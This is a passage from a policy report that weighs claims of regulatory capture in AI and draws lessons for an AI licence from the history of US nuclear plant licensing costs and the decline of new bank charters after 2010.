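*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers in recent decades. It raises at least as much concern about capture by lawyers, teachers, health care workers and other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens. If these groups captured an AI regulator, they would probably care more about what a model may do than about who may build it.

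In July 2026, the AI industry split over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Trump administration was considering restrictions, amid alarm about Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, organised a letter in their defence. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Anthropic releases no open-weight models and would gain if these cheaper rivals disappeared. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a company worried about misuse might also have declined to sign.

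Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese company Alibaba is better evidence of industry action. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had trained on the outputs of Anthropic's models on an unprecedented scale. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on foreign companies for this practice. A critic who calls this capture would have to show that the complaint led to sanctions and that the sanctions did the public more harm than good.

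On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Two weeks before the signing, Noah (2026) had warned in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* against leaving the matter to Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord keeps nobody out of the market, but it raises the worry that voluntary promises will take the place of law. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that earlier voluntary promises had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Legislators are still trying to regulate AI, however, and Schiff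 introduced his licensing bill on the day the White House announced the deadline for auditors.

The most recent accusation concerns Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to undergo outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

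Since Congress has not enacted the plan, Sacks's charge is a prediction, like Olney's. It is not absurd, because a wait that binds every leading developer costs each of them little in sales, and Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a smaller company could. But the wait would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a start-up far behind the frontier might never face it. Sacks would need to say which policy would serve the public better and, if the plan became law, show that Anthropic's lobbying was the reason. Companies that allege capture can have interests of their own, and Wei and colleagues question their sincerity when the allegation suits them.

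### Lobbying for weaker rules

AI companies have a longer record of trying to weaken binding rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry succeeds in weakening rules against the public interest, and note that much of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. They think it may also be easier to organise, since lower costs can benefit a whole industry while a barrier to entry benefits only some of its firms.

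The European Union's AI Act is the main example in AI policy. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen its open-source exemption and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. In the United States, trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

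Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025 for 27 known patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The most common patterns included arguing that regulation stifles innovation and violating existing law or interpreting it contentiously. The count describes how companies behave but does not measure capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that says a rule stifles innovation may be right, and the count does not show that policy changed as a result.

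Even so, there is stronger evidence that companies push for weaker rules than that they use rules to exclude rivals. If a licensing regime followed the same pattern, capture would mainly reduce its efficacy (the share of catastrophic risk it removes). Established developers might win easier tests or exemptions, while newcomers without lobbyists still paid the fees and waited for approval.

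## Nuclear power: did licensing cause the cost rise and the halt in new plants?

American utilities ordered 38 nuclear reactors in 1972, but after 1978 they ordered none for decades. The cost of a plant per kilowatt of capacity more than quadrupled after adjusting for inflation, from about $700 for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). Regulation tightened sharply over the same years, and critics of licensing often blame it for both the cost rise and the halt in orders. It was probably a large part of the cause, but much else went wrong at the same time, and nobody has managed to separate out regulation's share for the plants as a whole.

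### The two-step licence

A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It could get the permit with a preliminary design. It applied for the operating licence once the design was final and the plant partly built, and the AEC reviewed the application while construction continued. By the time the AEC decided, the utility had usually spent most of the money for the plant.

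*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found no rejected licence applications in the archives, because utilities withdrew the ones that were going badly. Nuclear licensing imposed its costs through the time it took and the redesigns it required, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out by rejecting their applications.

Three events changed the licensing system. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled for opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The ruling required the AEC to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant, covering more than radiation, and licensing stopped for about 18 months. In 1975, after Congress broke up the AEC over its double role, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of reactors. Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC issued no operating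 licences until February 1980 and imposed new requirements on both running and unfinished plants.

Benson measured how long each review took, from the filing of the application to the issue of the licence:

| Average review time | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under review at the time of the ruling | 40 months | 46 months |
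| Applied for after the ruling | 33 months | 82 months |

The operating licence figures overstate the delay caused by licensing. A plant that takes longer to build also spends longer under review, since the regulator cannot license an unfinished plant. The review of Watts Bar in Tennessee took extraordinarily long mainly because the utility had suspended construction. Construction permit reviews are a better measure of waiting, and they lengthened by 19 months. Not all of that increase was due to the court, because reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by only 50%.

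Opponents of nuclear power probably caused less of the delay than their reputation suggests. Benson cites Linda Cohen's 1979 study of objections raised at construction permit hearings. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections, yet reviews took 11 months longer where someone had questioned the plant's protection against accidents. Cohen concluded that the regulator's uncertainty about safety was the main cause of delay, and that procedural manoeuvres mostly failed. State governments may have had more effect later. Benson finds that operating licence reviews took about 9% longer where the state had filed one standard deviation more documents than usual, and that after 1971 the more liberal states filed more.

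### How much of the cost rise came from regulation

Most studies compare "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in a single night and so pay no interest. The Energy Information Administration calculated these for reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Of the $2,400 rise in cost per kilowatt, about $1,800 came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. Only $600 came from interest and from prices that rose during construction. Longer waits did not, by themselves, make plants four times as expensive. (Borrowing was unusually cheap for much of the period, since inflation exceeded the interest rate in five of the years from 1971 to 1981. The same delays would cost more at today's rates.)

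The agency estimated the effect of regulation on overnight costs by using the date construction began as a stand-in for the regulations then in force. With plant size, construction time and other factors held constant, overnight costs rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began. Over eight years, that rate doubles the cost, but actual overnight costs rose nearly fourfold. The starting date also reflects everything else that changed from year to year, so the 9% understates the effect of regulation if builders were learning from experience and overstates it if something else was making construction harder.

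The agency also found that a plant that took 1% longer to build cost 1.2% more, even excluding interest. It warned against concluding that delay itself raised the cost, because a long project may have suffered from new safety rules, poor management or both, and the data were not enough to tell which.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that across 107 American plants, overnight costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They then split the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 accounts and found that "indirect" expenses made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. In construction accounting, "indirect" expenses are overheads such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The term is unrelated to the indirect costs of licensing.

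The 72% does not measure regulation's share, because an engineer's salary goes into the same account whether she is redesigning a pipe to meet a new rule or correcting her firm's own mistake. The government database behind these figures lists the proliferation of safety rules among the causes, along with rework, changing designs, too little engineering before construction and low worker morale. Some of these problems follow from regulation, but others could happen on any badly run building site.

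Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate regulation's share for one structure, the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety-related interference, such as inspections that interrupted the work, roughly 40% to other declines in workers' performance, and 30% to research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the share for safety-related interference can't be applied to the whole plant. The categories also overlap. For example, some of the paperwork the NRC required after Three Mile Island falls under research and development.

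A more recent paper, *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole plant. It compares two model plants entering service in 1987, one typical and one well run. It attributes 22% of the difference in cost and 13% of the difference in construction time to the regulator, and 41% of the cost difference to the design and management team. The regulator's share depends on the assumption that it was responsible for designs being incomplete when construction began. Since both plants had to meet the standards of the 1980s, the comparison leaves out whatever those standards added to the cost of both. It does show how much builders could save under the same regulator, as the well-run plant cost 42% less than the typical one before interest.

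### New rules for half-built plants

The strongest evidence that regulation raised costs comes from plants that were under construction when the rules changed. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a pronuclear essay that quotes the paper. Overnight costs exclude interest, so interest cannot explain the cost increase. Lovering and colleagues point to licensing, regulatory delays and required changes to work already done.

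A late change is expensive because the utility pays for the work twice. Suppose a thin wall costs $10 million and a thick one $12 million. If the regulator requires thick walls before construction, the rule costs $2 million. If it requires them after the thin wall is built, the utility pays perhaps $3 million to demolish that wall and $12 million to replace it. If the work also delays the plant by six months, and the utility has already borrowed $1 billion at 10% a year, the delay adds $50 million in interest and brings the cost of the rule to $65 million.

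Changes like this were common in the 1970s. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 of the regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. The count probably exaggerates the change because, as Benson notes, many new guides may have explained existing rules. Even so, utilities expected an overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1974 and 1975, and the actual figure was $2,346.

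The two units of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania show how much longer a reactor could take if it was started a few years later. Unit 1 received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence six years later. Unit 2 received its permit in 1974, was still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and did not get its operating licence until 1987.

Still, the accident can't explain all of the 2.8-fold difference. Costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute. Also, among plants begun at the same time, those with better builders were more likely to be finished before the accident in 1979, which left more of the troubled projects in the later group. And some builders coped well with the new rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global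 Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that St. Lucie 2 in Florida, also under construction during the accident, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, a competitive price for a large plant.

Some of the late changes were reasonable. In the early 1970s, the AEC rewrote its criteria for the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core and applied them even to reactors that already had licences. Exempting those reactors would have saved money but left the public with plants that no longer met the AEC's own standard for preventing a meltdown.

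### Management, prices and demand

Poor management is the best-supported rival explanation for the costs. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside firm, according to the Energy Information Administration, and only their costs fell as they gained experience. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews which found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours because they were waiting for tools and materials, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel installed per hour of work fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell across American construction in those years, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear. The steepest drop came just after Three Mile Island, so regulation and management may both have contributed.

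The lack of standard designs is another common explanation. Utilities bought from several manufacturers and adapted each plant to its site, so builders had little chance to repeat what they had learned. But using a standard reactor was not enough to keep costs down. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most common American designs, and that in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

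The low prices of the early plants were also partly misleading. In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than coal. Manufacturers sold 13 plants on such terms before mid-1966. According to Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), the prices that utilities reported were far below what the manufacturers spent, so comparisons that start with these plants exaggerate the later rise. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and the regulator, and those after 1970 mainly to licensing changes that opponents had brought about, such as environmental reviews and stricter safety standards.

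### Why the orders stopped

The boom in orders ended before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered 33 reactors in 1974, four in 1975 and three in 1976, and they cancelled 16 in the last two of those years. Montgomery and Quirk found that utilities were also postponing plants because demand for electricity was weak and finance was hard to get. In the 1980s, high real interest rates and lower demand forecasts led utilities to abandon many more plants. Licensing made these projects slower and more expensive, and so more vulnerable to a fall in expected demand. But utilities would have had little reason to build plants they no longer needed under any regulator.

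Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, put much more weight on the Three Mile Island accident and the regulatory response to it. They compare the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the accident and that response. They estimate that the country would have about 200 more reactors today. They also calculate that a grid supplied almost entirely by nuclear power would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution.

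These numbers are probably far too high. A reactor ordered in 1973 might start up in the mid-1980s, so American construction would have dwindled in the late 1980s even without the accident, because orders had collapsed in 1975. A comparison of reactor counts that starts in 1979 wrongly attributes the effect of that collapse to the accident. The estimate of deaths also assumes that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that 40% of cancellations came before the accident, but they note that between 1980 and 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident. The accident does seem to have ended projects that might otherwise have survived. They are still right that the loss of reactors led to deaths, since coal plants replaced some of them and coal smoke kills people, and a safety regulator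 that looks only at reactors will not count those deaths.

### Countries where costs rose less

France, Japan, South Korea and China also require permission to build and run reactors, and none of them had a cost rise like the American one. Pielke gives the figures. France built a long series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose modestly within the series and more when France moved to new designs. Japan took about 48 months per reactor on average. Its costs fell in the 1970s, then rose and fluctuated from the 1980s. In South Korea, the overnight cost fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, then rose slightly. China's fell from about $5,180 for its first large imported plant to about $1,300 for its most recent design.

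A licensing requirement alone therefore doesn't make reactors unaffordable. The reason for the difference is harder to identify because these countries differed from the United States in several ways at once. South Korea had one state-owned company that built the same design repeatedly. China replaced imported parts with domestic ones at about half the price. In France and China too, large state-owned companies could apply lessons from one project to the next. These countries also changed their rules less abruptly than the United States did, but their experience cannot show how much of the saving came from that. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, even suggest that strengthening regulation, along with domestic supply chains, could make nuclear power more economically viable.

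The data are also disputed. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest. That objection matters less here, because excluding interest understates the cost of slow construction, and including it would make the American plants look worse beside the Japanese ones. A more serious problem, noted by Eash-Gates and colleagues, is that the costs reported by China, Japan and South Korea have had almost no independent verification.

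### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Benson asked whether reactors that spent longer under review later ran more safely. For 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020, he counted the reports that plants must send to the NRC about events such as unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures. A 1% longer operating licence review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports. At that rate, the roughly fourfold increase in average review time after Calvert Cliffs would correspond to 42% fewer reports. The length of the construction permit review made no detectable difference.

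He doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. He controlled for the reactor's age and size, the builders' experience and state politics, but a cautious utility might both take longer over its application and run its plant more carefully. Few of the reported events were serious, so the result provides little evidence about the risk of a meltdown. Even the Three Mile Island accident exposed people nearby to an average of less than two days' worth of natural background radiation, according to Poberejsky and Gex. If the stricter rules were worth their cost, it was mainly because they made a much worse accident less likely, and the American record contains no such accident.

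Benson's method may also miss the most valuable part of regulation. He compared reactors of similar age, so a rule that made all of them safer at once, like the new criteria for emergency cooling, would not show up in his results. But the typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, long after its licensing review had ended. Most of that improvement must have come from how utilities ran their plants and how the NRC oversaw them.

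### What faster review can achieve

Since 2024, the United States has been trying to speed up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of that year required the NRC to include the benefits of nuclear energy in its mission statement. In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to review all its rules and guidance. More than 25 sets of new rules are now in preparation, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

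Reviews have become faster. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, applied for a construction permit in March 2024. The NRC finished its safety review 21 months later, in December 2025, and has since issued the permit. By comparison, applications filed after Calvert Cliffs took an average of 33 months. But TerraPower still needs an operating licence, and a quick permit doesn't mean the plant will be cheap or finished on time.

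Delay costs the builder of a nuclear plant far more after the permit is issued than before. Suppose a company borrows at 8% to build a $10 billion plant and has spent $200 million when it applies for the permit. Getting the permit a year earlier saves $16 million in interest. Once the company has spent $8 billion, a year's delay costs $640 million in interest. Saving a year at either stage gets customers their electricity a year earlier.

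Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors both begun and finished this century, had a combined licence to build and operate, which removed the risk of finishing a plant and then waiting for permission to run it. They still cost about $35 billion. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy blamed components that failed their tests, late deliveries, too little engineering before construction and a workforce with no recent experience. Reforming the licence did not prevent any of this. The inexperience resulted from the long halt in construction, so to the extent that regulation caused the halt, regulation was still raising costs decades later.

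The reforms could also recreate the old problem of rules changing partway through a project, because a company that applies today does not know which of the 25 sets of rules will have changed by the time it wants to operate. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour quicker licensing, warn that sweeping changes can slow an agency down while its staff and applicants learn the new system. They recommend narrower measures, such as lower application fees and an end to mandatory hearings. Pielke would let the NRC require changes to a plant under construction only if it finds a substantial hazard.

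### What carries over to AI

Much of the nuclear cost rise came from construction expenses that AI developers do not face, such as concrete and the wages of workers waiting for parts. But a regulator who relied on nuclear history would underestimate how much a delay costs an AI developer, because a reactor may run for 60 years or more and an AI model has a much shorter useful life.

The risk that rules will change after companies have invested also applies to AI. A licence to release a model, like the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act, resembles a nuclear operating licence because the regulator decides after the developer has spent most of the money. Suppose a company trains a model for $225 million to meet the current standard, and the regulator then bans some of the training data. Complying may cost little if the company only has to add a filter, but if it has to retrain the model, it pays for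 most of the work twice, as the utilities did. Investors who expect this will demand higher returns or stay away, and a start-up with money for only one training run could not survive having to retrain.

An AI regulator could avoid changing the rules mid-project more easily than the NRC could. Fixing the rules for a reactor from permit to completion might mean ignoring ten years of new knowledge about accidents, whereas fixing them for an AI model from the start of training until release would usually delay a new rule by only a few months, until the next model. The regulator would still need an exception for serious hazards, and it would have to define them narrowly, because every new rule after Three Mile Island was a response to a serious hazard.

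## Banking: why almost no new banks opened after 2010

American bank regulators tightened their rules after the financial crisis of 2007–09, as nuclear regulators had after the Three Mile Island accident. An average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year opened from 2010 to 2024, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study of new ("de novo") banks. Bankers and politicians often blame regulation, but interest rates also collapsed in those years, the economy was weak and customers began to bank on their phones. Economists still can't say how much each factor contributed to the fall.

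### What a charter requires

The founders of a bank need a charter from a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, and deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Congressional Research Service's *De Novo Banks* (2024) explains that both authorities assess the business plan, the proposed directors and managers, and the bank's capital. Capital is mainly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

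Filing fees are small, with a median of $3,000 across the states, according to *Where Are All the New Banks?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). The main obstacle is capital. Before the crisis, founders could open a bank with about $10 million, but regulators have since typically required at least $20 million, industry advisers told S&P Global (Seay and Mangulabnan, 2026). ICBA, the small banks' trade association, reports a larger increase, from $7–9 million to $25–30 million, in *How to encourage de novo bank formation*, but it is campaigning for lower requirements.

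Capital differs from a fee because the bank keeps the money and can lend it, but having to raise more capital lowers the founders' return. A bank that earns $1.5 million a year returns 15% on capital of $10 million but only 7.5% on $20 million. Some founders also struggle to raise the money. BankMiami's organisers quickly raised most of the $32.5 million target set by regulators, then stalled for six months, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026).

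In 2009, the FDIC also extended its period of close supervision for new banks from three years to seven. During that time, a new bank had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, undergo more frequent examinations and get permission for any material change to its business plan (Goodwin, *FDIC Issues Letter Extending Supervisory Procedures for De Novo FDIC-Supervised Depository Institutions*, 2009). The agency extended the period because new banks were prominent among the failures of 2008 and 2009 (FDIC, 2016). It restored the three-year period in 2016.

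In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law responding to the financial crisis. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) cites a survey in which the median number of compliance employees at small banks rose from one to two in the three years after the Act.

### The applications that nobody filed

Unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, bank regulators rarely had to turn applicants down, as the annual figures for national charters in the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) show:

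| Period | Applications | Approvals | Applications per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | 1,236 | 1,025 | 65 |
| 2011–24 | 48 | 25 | 3 |
| 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 40 | 21 | 25 |

The fall in applications accounts for nearly all of the shortfall in new national banks. If the OCC had approved applications at the earlier rate of 83%, the 48 applications of 2011–24 would have produced 40 banks instead of 25. If founders had also kept applying at the earlier pace, there would have been about 750 new banks.

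The low number of applications doesn't clear the regulators, because founders who expected a refusal would have stayed away just as those who expected no profit did. Founders usually meet regulators before applying, and the Congressional Research Service notes that problematic applications often go no further. Jonathan Gould, who now heads the OCC, says regulators signalled for more than a decade that applicants "need not apply" (OCC, 2026). Gould has an interest in criticising his predecessors, but McCord and colleagues report that the organisers of the only new bank of 2013, which serves an Amish community in Pennsylvania, also found the process much longer and more intensive than it had been.

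### How much the weak economy explains

New banks depend more on short-term interest rates than established banks do. When rates fall, an established bank still collects interest on loans it made at higher rates, but a new bank has no such loans. New banks also keep about 22% of their assets in very short-term lending to other banks, compared with 4% at small established banks. This lending earned almost nothing after the Federal Reserve cut its main rate to nearly zero.

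Adams and Gramlich tried to measure how much of the fall this and the weak economy explain. They used data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013, a total of 118,000 observations, 97% of them with no new bank. Their model estimates the chance that a bank opens in a given county and year from the interest rate, population, income and other local conditions. It also includes a set of regulation variables, each of which changes from 0 to 1 when a major banking law takes effect, the last in 2010.

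To remove the effect of post-crisis regulation, Adams and Gramlich turned off the model's 2010 switch and used 2013 economic conditions. The model predicted 35 new banks, compared with 143 for 2006, a fall of 76%. A version that starts in 1999 and includes local credit records predicted a fall of 75%, and most other versions predicted falls between 61% and 86%. They conclude that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

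The effect of regulation can be much larger than the quarter of the decline that the weak economy leaves unexplained. With the healthy economy of 2006 and the 2010 switch turned on, the version of the model starting in 1999 predicted nine new banks instead of 136, a fall of 94%. The effects of the economy and the rules add up to far more than 100% because a founder can have two sufficient reasons to stay out. Suppose 100 groups are thinking of opening a bank, the weak economy alone would stop 75 of them, and the new rules alone would stop 94. Repealing the rules would then bring in at most 25 banks during the slump, but 94 in a healthy economy.

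The 94% doesn't measure the effect of regulation either, because the 2010 switch also picks up anything else that changed at about that time and is missing from the model, such as investors' fear after the crisis or an unusual effect of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich accept that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93% of the decline.

The study's 118,000 observations don't help with this problem. Population and income differ from county to county, so the data provide plenty of evidence about their effects. But interest rates and federal rules are the same in every county, so the study has only 38 years of evidence about theirs, and the 2010 switch is on in just four of those years.

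Existing banks stopped expanding into new areas at about the same time as new banks stopped opening, and the number of new credit unions fell too. The seven-year supervision period applied to neither group, so it can't be the whole explanation. Other regulation could still have contributed, since existing banks also had to comply with Dodd-Frank. Banks' overheads did not rise noticeably as a share of assets, which counts against a large increase in compliance costs. But McCord and colleagues caution that banks' financial statements don't list compliance costs separately, so savings elsewhere could have hidden an increase.

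### What happened when interest rates rose

McCord and colleagues also pointed out that, taken literally, the model predicts almost no new banks even after a full economic recovery. They doubted that thin interest margins were the main problem, because banks' net interest income was even lower during the recovery from the 1981–82 recession, when many more banks opened.

The next decade tested the low-interest explanation. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate to 2.5% in 2018, cut it to about zero in 2020 and raised it above 5% by mid-2023. Small banks' operating income rose markedly, but only nine new banks opened in 2023, the same number Adams and Gramlich's model had predicted for a healthy economy with the 2010 switch on. The exact match is partly luck, since the two counts cover slightly different institutions, but whatever lay behind the switch evidently outlasted low interest rates.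 That makes regulation or technology a more likely cause than a temporary loss of confidence.

Openings increased for a while, from six in 2011–16 to 59 in 2017–22, according to American Banker. The increase followed both the first rise in interest rates and the FDIC's return to a three-year supervision period, so it is consistent with either low rates or regulation having held openings down.

### The evidence for technology

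A bank once needed a local branch to serve a town, so a new bank could open in towns where large banks had no branch. Now a distant bank can serve those towns online, and a large bank can spread the cost of its app over millions of customers. Jones and colleagues think this is the main reason so few banks open.

They modelled the number of new banks nationwide each year from 1960 to 2023 using a Poisson regression, in which each factor multiplies the expected number instead of adding to it. They used national investment in computing equipment and software to represent technology. To represent regulation, they used the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, and the average capital new banks open with. Other factors include interest rates, economic growth, the movement of people out of rural areas and a tax change that favoured small banks.

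To compare the factors, Jones and colleagues changed each by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied over the period. With every factor at its average, the model predicts 182 new banks a year. A one-standard-deviation increase lowers that prediction by 88 for technology investment, 57 for opening capital and 34 for the number of Federal Register pages. At 2023 values, the model predicts 16 new banks, and nine opened.

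The paper gives two estimates of how many more banks would open each year if regulation were eased. The main text finds that reducing both pages and opening capital by one standard deviation would add 13, while the conclusion puts the gain at five to six. The larger figure follows from the model, which predicts 16 new banks a year. Fewer pages would add four (25%) and lower capital would add seven (44%). Multiplying the two (1.25 × 1.44) gives an increase of 80%, or 13 banks. The paper doesn't explain the smaller figure, but it may come from applying the same 80% to the actual average of about seven banks a year, which gives 5.6. Even the larger gain would leave the total below 30, far short of 185.

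This pessimism about deregulation depends on poor measures of regulation. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, so a thousand pages about fisheries count as much as a thousand about banks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. A noisy measure usually makes a cause look weaker than it is. Opening capital is a more direct measure, but the average includes only banks that opened, of which there was only one in 2013, and leaves out founders who gave up because regulators wanted $40 million.

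Technology has the opposite problem, because investment in computing has risen fairly steadily for decades. Its estimated effect may therefore include the effect of anything else that grew steadily, such as the size of the largest banks or the accumulated burden of old rules. Suppose indexes of technology and regulation both rise by one point a year while bank openings fall by six a year. The data fit perfectly if each point of technology prevents six openings and regulation prevents none. They fit equally well if each prevents three, or if technology adds two and regulation prevents eight. Only years in which the two indexes diverge can help distinguish these explanations, so the result may depend on a few unusual years.

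Jones and colleagues' own checks show that the estimated effect of regulation depends on how technology is measured. The effect shrank when they replaced technology investment with the share of customers who bank online or by phone, and grew when they used the spread of internet access instead. When they included both online banking and technology investment in the same model, investment was no longer statistically significant. They never included all three measures at once because the measures are too closely correlated.

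Technology also doesn't explain the timing well. Computing had been spreading for decades before the Great Recession, yet in every business cycle until then, annual openings peaked at about 2.5% of the number of existing banks. They then collapsed within a few years. The crisis and the regulatory response probably explain the sudden fall, while technology may partly explain the weak recovery.

### Since regulators began inviting applications

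In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, the FDIC's Travis Hill said the agency would seek a "healthy pipeline of new entrants". Seay and Mangulabnan report that regulators have since approved two banks with capital of $15 million and $19 million. In August 2026, the FDIC promised qualifying applicants provisional authorisation within 120 days (*Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications*, 2026).

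Applications to the OCC rose from one in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 22 in the first seven months of 2026. Technology did not go backwards in those years, so the jump is good evidence that regulators' attitudes had been deterring some applicants. But over half of the 40 applications from 2025 and 2026 involve digital assets, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Gould Discusses Digital Asset Innovation, GENIUS Next Steps* (2026). A 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) gave those firms another reason to apply by making one type of charter more attractive. Some may also have hurried, since American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026) cites a report that describes a "now-or-never moment" for applicants. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns of a backlog and too few staff, so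 later applicants may wait longer.

Openings have increased much less. Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, reports that four banks opened in 2025 and that the seventh of 2026 opened in September, with two more due within months. If both open in 2026, that year's total of nine will only match 2023's. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecast that easier rules will bring back few ordinary banks. However, founders need time to raise money, and some of the new applicants have yet to open.

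### What customers lost

The shortage of new banks shrank the industry more than bank failures did. The number of independent commercial banks fell by 836 between 2007 and 2013. McCord and colleagues report a simulation in which banks kept opening at a more typical rate and the number fell by only 269.

The loss to customers is less clear. Small banks specialise in lending to small businesses, but larger lenders have taken over much of that lending. Econ Focus' *Who Wants to Start a Bank?* reports that community banks' share of business loans under $1 million fell from 77% in 1997 to 43% in 2015. It also cites a study that found no evidence that small businesses prefer to borrow from community banks. New banks also failed at more than twice the rate of established ones in the years before the crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the banks that never opened would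 therefore have cost the deposit insurance fund money.

### What national totals could reveal about an AI licence

A long national data series can provide evidence against a proposed cause if the effect continues after the cause ends. For example, bank openings stayed low after interest rates rose. When several causes began together and persisted, the series can't show how much each contributed, so estimating that requires a natural experiment.

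Researchers would face the same problem if a country started licensing all frontier AI developers on the same date, because computing costs and investors' enthusiasm would also be changing. A licence required only above a fixed computing threshold would at least create a natural experiment, as long as not too many developers shrank their models to avoid it.

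## The GDPR: entry, investment and concentration before and after a data law

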